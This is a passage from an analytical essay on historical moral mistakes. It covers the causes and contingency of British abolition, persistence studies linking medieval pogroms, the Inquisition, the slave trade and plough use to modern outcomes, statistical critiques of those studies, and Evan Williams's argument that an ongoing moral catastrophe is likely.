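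Slave prices support Drescher. Eltis notes that slave prices were higher than they had ever been when governments suppressed the trade, and that traders were still shipping over 80,000 Africans a year in the 1820s. Slavery had become less profitable in a few places, such as Barbados, but Brown told 80,000 Hours that he knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave up slavery because it was no longer profitable.

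William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) adds up what Britain gave up.

| Cost to Britain | Size |
|---|---|
| Compensation to slave owners | £20 million, about 40 per cent of a year's Treasury spending |
| Dearer sugar after emancipation | £21 million over seven years |
| Enforcing abolition, 1807–67 | almost 2 per cent of national income a year |

The last figure probably includes some of the other costs. Eltis says the patrols against slave ships took ten per cent of Britain's naval resources by the 1840s, and a tenth of the navy cannot have cost 2 per cent of national income. Even so, abolition does well on the cost test, because Britain gave up a lot of money and gained little in return.

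For most supporters, though, the cost was small. The £20 million came to less than £1 for each of the roughly 24 million people in the United Kingdom. Hardly anyone in Britain owned slaves, and Brown compares signing a petition against slavery to taking a moral stand with no real consequences. The planters had the most to lose, and they opposed abolition until Parliament paid them.

Brown attributes the payment to the British elite's respect for private property. They saw freeing slaves without compensation as confiscation, and even landowners who disliked slavery worried about what Parliament might take next. The roughly 800,000 people freed by the Act got nothing, and most had to keep working for their former owners as unpaid "apprentices" until 1838. In Haiti, the former slaves themselves had to pay after France sent warships in 1825 and demanded 150 million francs for the planters who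 had lost their property. As with land in Australia, the law protected people who had relied on the mistake better than the people harmed by it.

### Disliking slavery and acting against it

Brown's *Moral Capital* (2006) examines why a movement against the slave trade began in Britain in the late 1780s and not earlier. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown points out that nearly every moral tradition had called slavery "against nature" in some way, so a sudden realisation that slavery was wrong cannot explain the timing. He adds that many eighteenth-century Britons who heard about the slave trade were horrified but did nothing, seeing slavery as a sad fact about how the world worked. Brown compares this to his own meat-eating, which he continues even though he thinks he cannot defend it.

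If many people already thought slavery was wrong, it did not last for lack of better arguments that it was wrong. This is hard to reconcile with the view that slavery lasted because of prevailing moral beliefs. Brown's account does include a change of belief, but about responsibility.

The Quakers, a small Protestant group with no priesthood to silence dissenters, began arguing among themselves about slavery in the 1680s. By the 1770s they were expelling members who kept slaves. They did this mainly to reaffirm what it meant to be a Quaker, and did not at first campaign to change the law. Their strongest communities were in places like Pennsylvania, where slaves were usually 5 to 10 per cent of the population. Barbados also had many Quakers in the late seventeenth century, but its economy depended on slaves. The few dissenters there soon fell silent, and the Barbados Quakers never became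 significant abolitionists.

The quarrel between Britain and its American colonies then made slavery useful in politics. Colonists claimed natural rights, British writers answered that slaveholders had no right to talk about liberty, and the colonists replied that British ships had brought the slaves. Neither side meant to free anyone, but both now treated slavery as a wrong for which someone was to blame. If owning slaves was shameful, a person or a nation could show virtue by opposing slavery, which is what Brown's title means by "moral capital." Thomas Clarkson, whom Brown considers the most important person in the English movement, was in his twenties when it began and hoped to make his name through it.

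Even with broad public support, the campaign needed two lucky political changes that had little to do with slavery. Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807 because William Pitt's death had brought in a short-lived ministry that included several opponents of the trade. It voted for emancipation in 1833, after the Reform Act of 1832 had weakened the planters' allies in the Commons.

### Whether abolition had to happen

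MacAskill argues from this history that abolition was *contingent*, meaning it could easily not have happened. He doesn't think economic growth would have ended slavery by itself. Machines did not take over cotton harvesting in the American South until after the Second World War, and slaves have also worked as servants, craftsmen and officials. He also doesn't see a steady moral trend. Chinese rulers abolished or restricted slavery several times, but it kept coming back until 1909. Nazi Germany used about eleven million forced labourers, and Saudi Arabia allowed slavery until 1962.

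According to MacAskill, Eltis thinks abolition was very likely once people in north-western Europe accepted that everyone had a right not to be coerced. MacAskill replies that people can live with an inconsistency for centuries. He says that independent antislavery movements in several countries would be strong evidence for Eltis, but that the French campaign was an offshoot of the British one. Pennsylvania is a harder case for him, since it passed a gradual emancipation law in 1780, seven years before campaigners formed the London committee against the slave trade. But its antislavery movement was not fully independent, because Quakers on both sides of the Atlantic read the same pamphlets.

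Brown is often cited for the strong view that abolition was an accident, but his position is more specific. He thinks the unlikely step was the creation of a movement. Once a campaign existed and would not go away, some success became much more probable. Suppose that in any given year there is a 3 per cent chance that politics will favour the abolitionists. (The number is invented.) The chance that they win within n years is

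1 − 0.97ⁿ,

which is 78 per cent after 50 years and 95 per cent after 100. Without a movement the chance stays close to zero. The calculation is too kind to the campaigners, because it assumes that they never give up or die out. MacAskill cites the historian Michael Taylor's suggestion that the British campaign could have stalled if it had not won by 1838, since two of its leaders, William Wilberforce and Zachary Macaulay, had died by then.

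Brown told 80,000 Hours that the changes of the nineteenth century were very unlikely, given the world of the eighteenth. He is more cautious in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, where he denies that today's consensus against slavery was inevitable but adds that he is not calling it unlikely or highly contingent. He now gives more weight to Enlightenment ideas than he did in his book, and thinks that Britain might still have had an antislavery movement if Clarkson had died as a child. Wyman-McCarthy points out that Brown stresses how unusual the moment was, while MacAskill stresses the choices that activists made in it.

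There is good evidence that slavery in the British colonies could have lasted decades longer. The evidence for MacAskill's further suggestion, that slavery might still be widespread and legal today, is much weaker. Every later campaign, war and revolt would also have had to fail in most of the countries that mattered. Abolition spread around the world in a single wave, so we have no second case to test the suggestion against.

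### Revolt and war

MacAskill's critics think he misidentified what abolition was contingent on. Schliesser (2022), in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, complains that MacAskill celebrates Benjamin Lay, an eccentric Quaker who denounced slaveholders decades before the abolition movement began, but never mentions Toussaint Louverture, John Brown or Abraham Lincoln. Schliesser says MacAskill credits the end of slavery to moral change rather than to revolution, war or payments to slave owners. Logos' *What We Owe the Past* adds that MacAskill cites the Marxist historian Robin Blackburn against Williams, although Blackburn considered his own findings consistent with a strong version of Williams's thesis. It also objects that MacAskill omits Lay's hostility to the values of the marketplace.

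MacAskill acknowledges that a full account would cover the resistance of enslaved people. He sets it aside because enslaved people have always resisted, for obvious reasons, and he wants to explain the more surprising fact that people who benefited from slavery attacked it.

This is a fair reason for studying the Quakers, but it doesn't justify leaving revolt out when judging whether abolition had to happen. If enslaved people resist everywhere and always, slavery is under constant pressure whether or not anyone writes pamphlets. Resistance also succeeded in some places and failed in others, and in two French colonies the fighting decided whether slavery returned. In 1791 slaves rose in Saint-Domingue, the richest slave colony in the Americas. French officials there declared slavery abolished in 1793, largely to win the rebels over, and the government in Paris extended this to all its colonies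 the next year. Napoleon's government reversed the policy for both Guadeloupe and Saint-Domingue in 1802. Its troops crushed resistance in Guadeloupe, where slavery then lasted until 1848, but they lost in Saint-Domingue, which became independent as Haiti in 1804.

Haiti is also a counterexample to Brown's claim in *Making Sense of Moral Change* that no country abolished slavery without Britain's example or force. Britain was still a leading slave-trading nation when the rebels freed themselves, and it spent five years trying to conquer the colony and preserve slavery there.

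Slave revolts also helped the British abolition campaign. MacAskill notes that a rising in Jamaica in 1831–32 helped to convince members of Parliament that slavery endangered the colonies. Eltis estimates that about one slave voyage in ten had a major rebellion. The cost of guarding against these rebellions meant traders carried far fewer people than they otherwise would have.

In the United States, the Civil War freed about 4 million people, five times as many as the British Act did. Beliefs about slavery still mattered, because the southern states seceded after voters elected a president who opposed its spread. But the slaveholders gave up slavery because they lost the war, not because they changed their minds.

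### Anderson on moral bias

In *Moral bias and corrective practices* (2015), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson examines the arguments that American abolitionists used and concludes that these arguments were largely ineffective against the bias of people who held power over slaves. She thinks moral philosophers should find this disturbing.

Opponents of slavery often appealed to the Golden Rule, that we should treat others as we would want to be treated. A slaveholder could accept the rule and say that in a slave's place he would want a kind master. He could add that the rule doesn't require a judge to free a thief, even though the judge would want to go free in the thief's place. Both sides accepted the principle but disagreed about how to apply it.

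Another method, which philosophers now call *reflective equilibrium*, is to adjust general principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together. Slaveholders could also use this method to reach consistent views that permitted slavery. They started from passages in the Bible that accept slavery and from a belief in white superiority that many white abolitionists shared.

Anderson argues that moral principles are tools for settling conflicts between people, and that the powerful can shape them to suit themselves. A master rarely has to answer slaves' complaints, so he can keep believing that none are justified. More abstract reasoning won't help him, because his bias will affect that reasoning too. Anderson thinks enslaved people did more to correct such bias by running away, testifying, rebelling and fighting. Their resistance made it harder to believe that they were content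 or unfit for freedom, and it forced other people to deal with their claims.

Anderson wants moral inquiry to be more like science in this respect. In the Prindle Institute's *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she discusses testing moral ideas through "experiments in living", in which people try out a way of living together and see what goes wrong. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, treats emancipation in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States as experiments of this kind. She argues that people are more likely to notice bias when everyone affected helps design and interpret the experiment. Many abolitionists had assumed that freed people would keep working on plantations for wages, but in Jamaica many left to farm their own plots. Brown admits that even sympathetic campaigners had rarely asked enslaved people what they wanted.

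One objection to Anderson's case against moral argument is that it comes from a single country, the one where such argument failed worst. Her lecture also looks at two other countries, but mostly at what happened there after slavery. Emancipation came about differently elsewhere.

| Place | When slavery ended | What brought it about | What owners got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | Gradually, from 1780 | A vote of the legislature | Labour of slaves' children until age 28 |
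| Haiti | 1793–1804 | Revolt and war | An indemnity that France imposed in 1825 |
| British colonies | 1833–38 | Petitions, revolt and a reformed Parliament | £20 million and several years' unpaid labour |
| United States | 1863–65 | Civil war | Nothing, except in Washington, D.C. |
| Brazil | 1888 | A law passed after mass escapes from plantations | Nothing |

Pennsylvania and Britain are the difficult cases for the claim that moral argument achieves little. In both, people who were not slaves voted to end slavery without a war. The broad claim can't be right, since hundreds of thousands of Britons signed petitions after hearing the arguments. But most of them had no power over slaves and nothing to lose. A narrower claim, that argument seldom corrects people who hold power over the victims, also holds in Britain, where the planters gave way only when Parliament outvoted and paid them. The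 main exceptions are the American Quakers who freed their slaves, though they also faced expulsion if they refused.

### Beings who cannot protest

If Anderson is right, bias against those who cannot resist should be even harder to correct than the bias against slaves was. Farm animals cannot petition or organise a revolt, and people who are not born yet cannot do anything, so nobody has to answer to them. Taken strictly, her argument might seem to imply that their treatment could never improve.

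People can act for others who have no voice, as British petitioners did for slaves they would never meet. Many countries have laws against cruelty to animals and small children, though neither group campaigned for them. Wilberforce also helped to found Britain's society for the prevention of cruelty to animals in 1824, as did Thomas Fowell Buxton, who led the fight for emancipation in Parliament.

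But the history of abolition suggests two limits on what advocates can do for victims. Advocates can misjudge what victims want, and no one will correct the mistake if the victims can't speak. Advocates also get much further when their supporters have little to lose. The British public could oppose slavery without giving up much, whereas most people who object to factory farming would have to change what they eat every day. Enslaved people could also make slavery more expensive by escaping or rebelling, but chickens can't raise a farm's costs this way. Brown expects that people may one day look back on meat-eating with disbelief. He imagines this happening once alternatives are plentiful and giving up meat requires little sacrifice.

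## Beliefs and harms that outlast their causes

Governments had stopped the Atlantic slave trade by the late 1860s. Yet two economics papers report that the parts of Africa that lost the most people to slave traders are still poorer than the rest, and that people there trust each other less. Other researchers have traced German antisemitism to the Black Death and low incomes in parts of Spain to the Inquisition. If these findings are right, a mistaken idea can go on doing damage for centuries after people have rejected it, but some of the most striking results may be statistical accidents.

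### How a persistence study works

A *persistence study* is a statistical study that links a historical event to differences between places centuries later. Researchers measure the event place by place, for example by listing which towns killed their Jews in 1349. They then measure something in the same places much later, such as votes or incomes, and fit an equation like

Y(i) = a + b × H(i) + c × X(i) + e(i).

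Y is the later outcome in place i and H is the historical event. X stands for *controls*, other features of the place that might explain the outcome, such as its size or religion, and e is whatever the other terms don't account for. The researchers want to know b, the difference in outcome associated with the event among otherwise similar places.

A large b doesn't prove that the event caused the outcome, because something older may have caused both. One remedy is to compare close neighbours, which tend to share a climate, a ruler and an economy. Another is to find an *instrument*, something that made the event more likely but could have affected the later outcome only through the event.

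Chance could also produce a large b, so researchers divide b by its standard error, which measures how imprecise the estimate is, to get a number called t. If there is no real link, t should be above 2 or below −2 only about one time in twenty. The *p-value* is the probability of getting a result at least this strong if there is no real link, and by convention a result is significant if p is below 0.05.

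### Pogroms in 1349 and antisemitism in the 1920s

The plague killed at least a third of Europe's people between 1348 and 1350, and many Christians accused Jews of causing it by poisoning wells. Interrogators extracted confessions under torture, and the story spread from town to town. The mistake was avoidable, since the pope intervened on the Jews' behalf and the medical faculties of Paris and Montpellier declared the accusation false. In Basel, citizens marched to the city hall and made the council swear to burn the Jews. About 600 died in a wooden house built for the purpose on an island in the Rhine.

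Voigtländer and Voth (2012), in *Persecution Perpetuated*, studied 325 German towns that had Jewish communities both before the plague and in the 1920s. Townspeople in 235 of them attacked the Jews in 1348–50.

| | Towns with no plague pogrom | Towns with a plague pogrom |
|---|---|---|
| Towns with a violent attack on Jews in the 1920s | 1.1% | 8.2% |
| Nazi vote, May 1928 | 2.7% | 4.0% |
| Deportations after 1933, per 100 Jewish residents | 24.2 | 35.6 |
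| Towns with an attack on a synagogue in November 1938 | 79.1% | 93.8% |

The gap in the Nazi vote between towns with and without a plague pogrom was 1.4 percentage points after controlling for population and the shares of Protestants and Jews. Matching each town to its nearest neighbours with a different history, typically about 20 miles away, gave a gap of 1.2 points. Königheim and Wertheim, for example, are 6.4 miles apart. Wertheim had a plague pogrom and gave the Nazis 8.1 per cent of the vote in 1928, while Königheim had none and gave them 1.6 per cent.

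These towns might simply have been more right-wing or more violent. Voigtländer and Voth tested the first possibility using a split in the German National People's Party, which had expelled some of its loudest antisemites after the murder of the Jewish foreign minister Walther Rathenau in 1922. In the election of May 1924, the expelled faction's new party seems to have done better in towns with a medieval pogrom, although one of the three estimates is not statistically significant. The old party, which was also nationalist but less antisemitic, did worse there. Violent crime before the First World War also predicted later antisemitism, but controlling for it did not change the effect of the pogroms.

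The weakest step is treating a pogrom as a measure of what a town believed. In Strasbourg, the council meant to protect the Jews, but a mob led by the butchers' and tanners' guilds overthrew it, so the outcome there depended on local politics as well as on hatred. The most quoted result, that attacks in the 1920s were six times more likely in towns with a plague pogrom, is also fragile. There were 19 attacks in 232 towns with a plague pogrom and one in 88 towns without, so one more attack in the smaller group would have cut the ratio to less than four.

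The study explains differences between towns better than it explains German antisemitism as a whole. Mobs or officials damaged synagogues in almost four-fifths of the towns with no medieval pogrom. Voigtländer and Voth combined their measures of modern antisemitism into one index, on which towns with a plague pogrom scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher. But the pogroms and basic controls together account for only about 5 per cent of its variation.

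### How a hatred passes down

Germany had few Jews between about 1550 and the seventeenth century, so people in many towns must have passed on a hatred of Jews without having met any. Economists usually explain this by upbringing, since children imitate adults and parents try to raise children who share their views, even when those views are of no use to them.

Public customs may have helped keep hatred of Jews alive. Passion plays portrayed Jews as the killers of Christ, and some churches displayed carvings of Jews with a sow. The Bavarian town of Deggendorf celebrated its 1337 attack on the Jews every year until 1968.

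It also mattered that few people moved. Newcomers made up about 2 per cent of a typical town per generation before 1820, and perhaps 10 per cent afterwards. Counting sixteen generations before 1820 and three after, and following a single line of descent, the chance that a resident's family had been in the same town since 1350 is

0.98¹⁶ × 0.9³ ≈ 0.53.

If the later figure was 20 per cent, the chance falls to about 0.37. Many townspeople may therefore have descended from people who took part in the pogroms or refused to.

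The exceptions support this account. In cities that grew fast after 1750, mostly through immigration, the medieval pogroms no longer predicted modern antisemitism. They also barely predicted it in the cities of the Hanseatic League, a trading alliance in northern Germany, where hostility to outsiders was bad for business. The link was weaker in southern towns that were open to trade, but these towns were no less antisemitic overall. Trade there seems to have reduced the old differences between towns without making people more tolerant. Mountains and distance from a large city made no clear difference, which counts against the idea that isolation alone preserves old beliefs.

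Nobody observed parents teaching antisemitism to their children over six centuries, and Voigtländer and Voth admit they cannot be certain that it persisted this way. An economic motive might also have sustained it. But the medieval conditions that made pogroms more likely, such as a town's age and market rights, do not predict twentieth-century antisemitism.

### The *Malleus Maleficarum* and the witch trials

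The German study has to infer people's beliefs from their actions. The witch trials allow a more direct test of whether an idea caused persecution, because much of the idea was set out in a book, and we know when and where it was printed.

Europeans had believed in magic for centuries, but medieval courts seldom prosecuted it. In the fifteenth century some theologians began to argue that witches had made pacts with the devil and were conspiring to destroy Christian society. This conceptual mistake led magistrates to treat a storm or an outbreak of plague as evidence of a plot. Heinrich Kramer, a Dominican inquisitor, set out the theory in the *Malleus Maleficarum* of 1487, along with instructions for judges that endorsed torture and hearsay. Between 1450 and 1750 courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about half of them.

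Doten-Snitker, Pfaff and Hsiao (2024), in *Ideational Diffusion and the Great Witch Hunt in Central Europe*, examined when 553 cities in and around the Holy Roman Empire held their first witch trial. They counted 28 editions of the *Malleus*, printed in nine cities. A city's odds of starting witch trials were about 30 per cent higher when printers had issued 2.8 editions in the previous ten years than when they had issued the average of about 1.1.

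However, cities near the presses were no more likely to begin trials than cities far away. This is the study's weakest step. Without distance, every city has the same score in a given year, so the result shows only that trials began more often when printers were issuing the book. A general rise in fear of witches could have increased both the printing and the trials. Doten-Snitker and colleagues reply that if demand for persecution had driven the printing, the cities that printed the book should have held more trials. Only five of the nine held any, and three of those held none after 1489. But this is also a problem for their own theory, since people in those cities could presumably get the book most easily.

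There is better evidence that cities copied each other. A city was more likely to start holding witch trials if courts nearby had recently tried many people, and if it had trade links to other well-connected cities. Unusual temperatures and rainfall made no difference, which counts against the theory that people blamed witches for bad harvests, at least in cities. There is also direct evidence that officials used the *Malleus*. Nuremberg's council consulted it in 1489 when weighing charges against residents, and authorities in Trier cited it to justify trials in the early 1580s. The book probably helped cause trials by giving officials a reason and a procedure for them, but we can't tell from the statistics how many.

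Trade seems to have helped witch trials, a new persecution, to spread, although it weakened an older persecution in the German towns. Merchants may bring in new ideas, good or bad, while newcomers may weaken existing local beliefs. The Hanseatic trading cities do not quite fit this pattern, because their odds of starting witch trials were 82 per cent lower than those of other cities, but they were also farther from the religious wars and from the places that printed the *Malleus*.

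### Harm without the original belief

In the Spanish and African cases, researchers argue that people learned to distrust each other because of persecution or enslavement, and that this distrust lasted. They do not claim that the original mistake survived.

The Spanish Inquisition tried people for heresy and lesser religious offences from the late fifteenth century until 1834. In a 2021 study, Mauricio Drelichman, Jordi Vidal-Robert and Hans-Joachim Voth used records of about 67,000 trials to measure how often it was active in each municipality. Income per person is now about €19,450 a year in places where they found no persecution, and below €18,000 where the Inquisition was active in three years out of four. They estimate that Spain would be about 4 per cent richer without the Inquisition. The places with the most persecution also have less trust and fewer people with higher education.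 This makes sense, since neighbours could denounce each other in secret and unusual learning could attract suspicion.

Inquisitors chose where to go, and if they concentrated on places that were already in decline, the poverty came before the persecution. The three economists think this unlikely because tribunals were funded partly by confiscated property and so had a reason to pursue the rich. But there are no income figures for Spanish towns from before the Inquisition, so the economists could check this only indirectly.

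In a 2008 study, Nathan Nunn combined shipping records with documents that gave slaves' ethnic origins to estimate how many people each of 52 African countries lost to the slave trade, relative to its land area. By his estimates, a country with average income would be about 50 per cent richer if its losses had been one standard deviation lower. Traders might have taken more people from places that were already poor, so he used distance to the overseas slave markets as an instrument. This is the weakest step, because a country's location also affected its other trade and its colonisation, which could have influenced its income too.

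Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon then looked at surveys of some 20,000 people in 17 African countries. Members of ethnic groups that had lost more people to the slave trade said they trusted their neighbours, relatives and local councils less. The effect was modest, at roughly 0.1 to 0.15 standard deviations. Among people living outside their group's old territory, the history of their ethnic group mattered more than the history of the place where they now lived, which suggests that families passed on the distrust. It is harder to show that the slave trade created the distrust, since groups that already distrusted each other may have been more likely to sell each other's members.

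This distrust was sensible at first, because some captives had been tricked or sold by people they knew. It becomes a mistake only if people remain distrustful after the danger has passed, and then the victims' descendants are harmed by a wrong that others committed.

### A belief that outlasted the plough

A belief can also outlast the material conditions that produced it. The economist Ester Boserup suggested in 1970 that ploughs had shaped ideas about women's work. A heavy plough takes a lot of upper-body strength, so men did most of the fieldwork where farmers used one, and women worked more in the home. Where people farmed with hoes, women did much of the fieldwork.

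In 2013, Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn tested whether ancestral plough use still affects women's roles by matching countries today to the farming methods of their inhabitants' ancestors. The share of women in the labour force was roughly 15 percentage points lower in countries whose ancestors had all used the plough than in countries where none had. People in the plough countries were also more likely to say that men should have priority when jobs are scarce. To help isolate the plough's effect, the researchers used an instrument for plough use based on whether the land suited crops that benefit from ploughing, such as wheat, or crops that benefit less, such as millet.

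They then looked at the children of immigrants, who share a country's laws and labour market but have parents from different places. Daughters of parents from plough-using societies worked less outside the home than other immigrants' daughters. If this comparison is sound, the old division of labour had become a belief about what women should do, which families kept after leaving the farm. The weak point is that plough-using societies cluster in Europe, North Africa and much of Asia, which differ from the rest of the world in many other ways.

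### When neighbouring places look alike

That kind of clustering can produce a strong result where there is no real link. If a researcher records the weather at 100 houses on one street, the 100 measurements contain hardly more information than one, because the same rain falls on every house. Neighbouring towns and countries usually resemble each other too, though less closely, in income, religion and history. Statisticians call this *spatial correlation*. A standard test that treats every place as independent overstates the evidence.

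Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, show how badly this can mislead. They scattered 250 imaginary towns over a square and gave each town two random numbers, one for a historical event and one for a modern outcome. The two numbers were unrelated, but nearby towns received values so similar that, for estimating an average, the 250 towns were worth only about 12 independent ones (250 divided by 20.5). When Conley and Kelly repeated this many times, the t-statistic for the relationship between the two numbers exceeded 2 in absolute value in 38 per cent of the trials, instead of the expected 5 per cent. In 8 per cent it exceeded 4, which a researcher working with real data would normally regard as overwhelming evidence.

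Broad geographic trends cause a similar problem. Many things in Italy change from north to south, so almost any two of them will seem related.

The economist Morgan Kelly had first raised concerns five years earlier in *The standard errors of persistence* (2019), which replaced the historical variable in 27 published studies with random numbers that were similar in nearby places. In most of the studies, these numbers often explained the modern outcome better than the real history did. Kelly's *Understanding Persistence* (2020) applied three basic checks for geographic trends to 25 studies, and the effects typically shrank by more than half.

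Conley and Kelly later retested 30 studies with a more careful method. They added a smooth function of location to each equation to account for broad geographic patterns, then divided the map into a few large blocks, usually four, and treated each block as roughly one independent piece of evidence. Only two studies' results remained significant at the 5 per cent level. The table gives their results for the studies above, except the one on witch trials, which they did not examine.

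| Historical event and later outcome | Sample in the retest | p-value, original method | p-value, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquisition and income | 546 places | below 0.001 | 0.03 |
| Plague pogroms and the Nazi vote | 320 towns | 0.012 | 0.07 |
| Plough and women's employment | 139 countries | below 0.001 | 0.18 |
| Slave trade and income | 52 countries | 0.003 | 0.24 |
| Slave trade and trust in neighbours | 17,644 people | below 0.001 | 0.58 |

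The Inquisition result holds up partly because persecution varied so much from one town to the next. Broad geography explains only 8 per cent of that variation, compared with 74 per cent of the variation in plough use. But the Inquisition and pogrom results both fail a stricter test, in which Conley and Kelly estimated each link separately in each block and checked whether the estimates agreed.

A high p-value does not show that there was no effect. Conley and Kelly say they are not trying to disprove any particular study. History may matter as much as its proponents believe, but the data are too weak to tell. Their correction can also remove a real effect. If slave traders did the most damage along one long stretch of coast and impoverished the whole region, a control for broad geography will absorb much of that damage. They also added a control for malaria to the study of African incomes,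 and a less demanding correction gives that study a p-value of 0.09 instead of 0.24. The evidence for the finding on trust is weaker, because it is not close to significance under either correction.

Voigtländer and Voth had already answered part of the objection. A trend across all of Germany cannot easily explain a difference between towns 20 miles apart, and they report that their main results hold within provinces and after a correction for spatial correlation. Their comparisons are not fully independent, though, because only 90 towns had no plague pogrom, and each had to be matched with several others.

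The German finding still seems the best supported of the five, even though the Inquisition study has a lower p-value. The German evidence includes several measures of antisemitism and comparisons of close neighbours, and the party split of 1922 helps separate hatred of Jews from right-wing politics in general. The link between the Inquisition and Spanish incomes is the next best supported. The evidence on the plough and the slave trade is suggestive at most, though evidence from the children of immigrants gives the plough theory some support that does not depend on comparing countries.

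### Persistence and permanence

Even a sound persistence study does not show that an effect is permanent. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a difference between two towns shrinks by 5 per cent each generation. After nineteen generations, or almost 600 years, 38 per cent of the original difference would remain. A good study could detect that, but the difference would still be shrinking. At 10 per cent per generation, only 14 per cent would remain.

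Most of these studies measure the outcome at about one date, so they cannot show whether the effect is fading. The German study covers several dates, but its evidence is mixed. In 1930, towns with a plague pogrom gave the Nazis about 1.4 percentage points more of the vote than other towns did, much the same gap as in 1928. In 1933 they gave the Nazis no more than other towns did. By then the party had toned down its antisemitism and was attracting millions of voters with other grievances, whose votes obscured the earlier pattern, so the 1933 result does not mean that the old hatred had died out. The better evidence of fading comes from the cities with many immigrants, where medieval history no longer predicted later antisemitism.

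Differences between places can also last while attitudes change everywhere. Opinions about working women have changed greatly since the 1960s, in countries with and without a history of ploughing. A country may still rank low on women's employment but have far more women in paid work than it had two generations ago.

Still, an old prejudice can do permanent harm before it fades. Medieval pogroms no longer predicted a town's vote in 1933, but the towns that had carried them out later deported a larger share of their Jews than other towns did.

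## What the historical sample leaves out

Terra nullius, forced sterilisation and the Great Leap Forward are well known because they ended in disaster and because almost everyone now agrees that they were wrong, so they are not a random sample of mistaken ideas. Cases like these can show that mistaken ideas sometimes contribute to permanent harm, but not how often they do, or how likely it is that people today are making a similar mistake.

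### The inductive argument

In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015), the philosopher Evan Williams argues that such a mistake is probably happening now. He defines a moral catastrophe as serious wrongdoing (closer to death or slavery than to insult) that has many victims and that many members of a society are responsible for. By this definition, Americans who owned no slaves but bought what slaves produced shared responsibility for the catastrophe of slavery.

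Williams begins his first argument by claiming that people can do great wrong while sincerely believing that they are doing right, whether their error is moral or factual. One antisemite might have wanted to kill all Jews as a punishment for rejecting Jesus, and another because he believed in a Jewish plot against civilisation, but both supported the same crime. Williams then observes that nearly every past society oppressed people for irrelevant reasons, exploited foreigners or fought needless wars, and routinely used torture. Many of the people responsible seem to have thought well of themselves. The Romans were proud of having abolished human sacrifice, which was real progress, but they still crucified people and owned slaves. People today can likewise see how much better their values are than their ancestors', but not how much is still wrong with their own. Williams adds that the first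 generation to get everything right will probably have parents who got nearly everything right. His own parents grew up in the era of racial segregation, which suggests that his generation is not the first.

A blog post on the paper, *Are we in the midst of an ongoing moral catastrophe?* (2019), says the more vulnerable premise is that the present resembles the past, since people may have finally worked out what morality requires. The post dismisses this possibility as arrogant because most of us are still unsure, for example, how much to give to charity and whether to eat meat.

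The premise about the past also has a weakness. Williams says he is not a historian and is relying on his own impression. Many people who took part in past wrongs recognised them as wrong. Governor King considered Aboriginal people the real owners of the land he governed, and many eighteenth-century Britons were horrified by the slave trade but did nothing about it. If this was common, the induction gives reason to think that societies today are also doing grave wrongs that many people already recognise. Meat-eating may be one. More research in ethics would do little to stop such wrongs.

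### The disjunctive argument

Williams's second argument is that there are too many ways to go wrong for any society to avoid them all. People may be mistaken about who matters, what harms them, what promises require, how to share wealth, how to punish, whether to help distant strangers, or what they owe to future generations. Even someone fairly confident in each answer should doubt that all of them are right.

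If there are n possible errors, each with probability p, and they are independent, the chance of making at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With ten possible errors at 5 per cent each, the chance of making at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent, if the errors are independent. Williams uses fifteen, which gives 54 per cent. He considers this conservative because a full list would be longer, some errors are more likely than 5 per cent, and many are opposites. For example, a society may punish criminals too harshly or too leniently, but it can't do both to the same people.

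Opposite errors matter less than he implies. If the ten errors form five pairs of opposites, the chance of avoiding both errors in a pair is 90 per cent, and the chance of making at least one of the ten is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent.

A common cause makes much more difference. *The possibility of an ongoing moral catastrophe*, a later essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that shares most of Williams's title, argues that most past atrocities came from caring about too few beings. A society with that fault would probably make several errors at once. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a society has such a fault, in which case each of the ten errors has a 21 per cent chance, and that otherwise each has a 1 per cent chance. Each error still has an overall chance of 5 per cent, but the chance of at least one falls to

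0.2 × (1 − 0.79¹⁰) + 0.8 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰) ≈ 0.26.

| How the ten errors are related | Chance of at least one | Average number, if there is at least one |
|---|---|---|
| No two can occur together | 50% | 1 |
| Independent | 40% | 1.2 |
| Common cause, as above | 26% | 1.9 |
| All occur or none does | 5% | 10 |

The expected number of errors is one half in every row, so a common cause makes a society less likely to be making at least one grave mistake. But a society that is making one is probably making others too.

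The 5 per cent figure matters at least as much, and it is only a guess. If ten independent errors each have a 1 per cent chance of occurring, the chance of at least one is about 10 per cent. If each has a 10 per cent chance, it is about 65 per cent. People would also disagree about which errors to include. The essay's candidates include factory farming, falling birth rates, having children, and secularism that sends people to hell. One reader replied that people today are less likely than slave owners to have their facts wrong, and should look harder at how they justify suffering they already know about.

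### Biases in the list of known mistakes

Most obviously, the sample leaves out mistakes that people still make without recognising them, so it understates the total number. In 1927 an American judge listing his country's moral errors might well have included slavery and left out forced sterilisation, which the Supreme Court had just upheld. A list made today may have similar gaps, perhaps about digital minds.

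Mistakes that people corrected early are also missing, because they left little trace. Suppose a thousand false theories of farming circulate in a century and governments impose ten of them. A history of famines will include only some of those ten. Readers can learn from it how much damage a false theory does once a state enforces it, but they may also conclude that false theories usually end in famine. This bias makes mistaken ideas look more dangerous and longer-lasting than they typically are.

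After a disaster, people often look for an idea to blame. The British colonial secretary called the Xhosa cattle-killing a "delusion", which drew attention away from the land his government was taking. Lysenko's biology makes a better story than a grain quota that adjusted a year late, but the quota caused far more deaths than the sparrow campaign did. This tendency exaggerates the role of ideas, and the four tests only partly correct for it when applied to cases that became famous for their ideas.

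Hindsight makes mistakes look more avoidable than they were, because people remember the warnings that came true. George Winters was right about Canada's cod, but Song Jian's group also warned of a catastrophe, and China's leaders listened, with terrible results. Officials have to choose between warnings before they know which will come true. A dissenter who was later proved right is therefore weak evidence that a mistake was avoidable, unless he had better arguments at the time. Winters did, because he had identified a specific flaw in the department's method.

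Finally, people judge the past by their present values. If those values are wrong, the list includes some things that were not mistakes and omits others that were, so it could overstate or understate how common mistakes were. Judging by present values also makes history look like progress whether or not there has been any. Even if values changed at random, distant ancestors would usually disagree with us more than recent ones, and so would seem worse. However, some judgements have independent support, such as the objections enslaved people made to slavery at the time.

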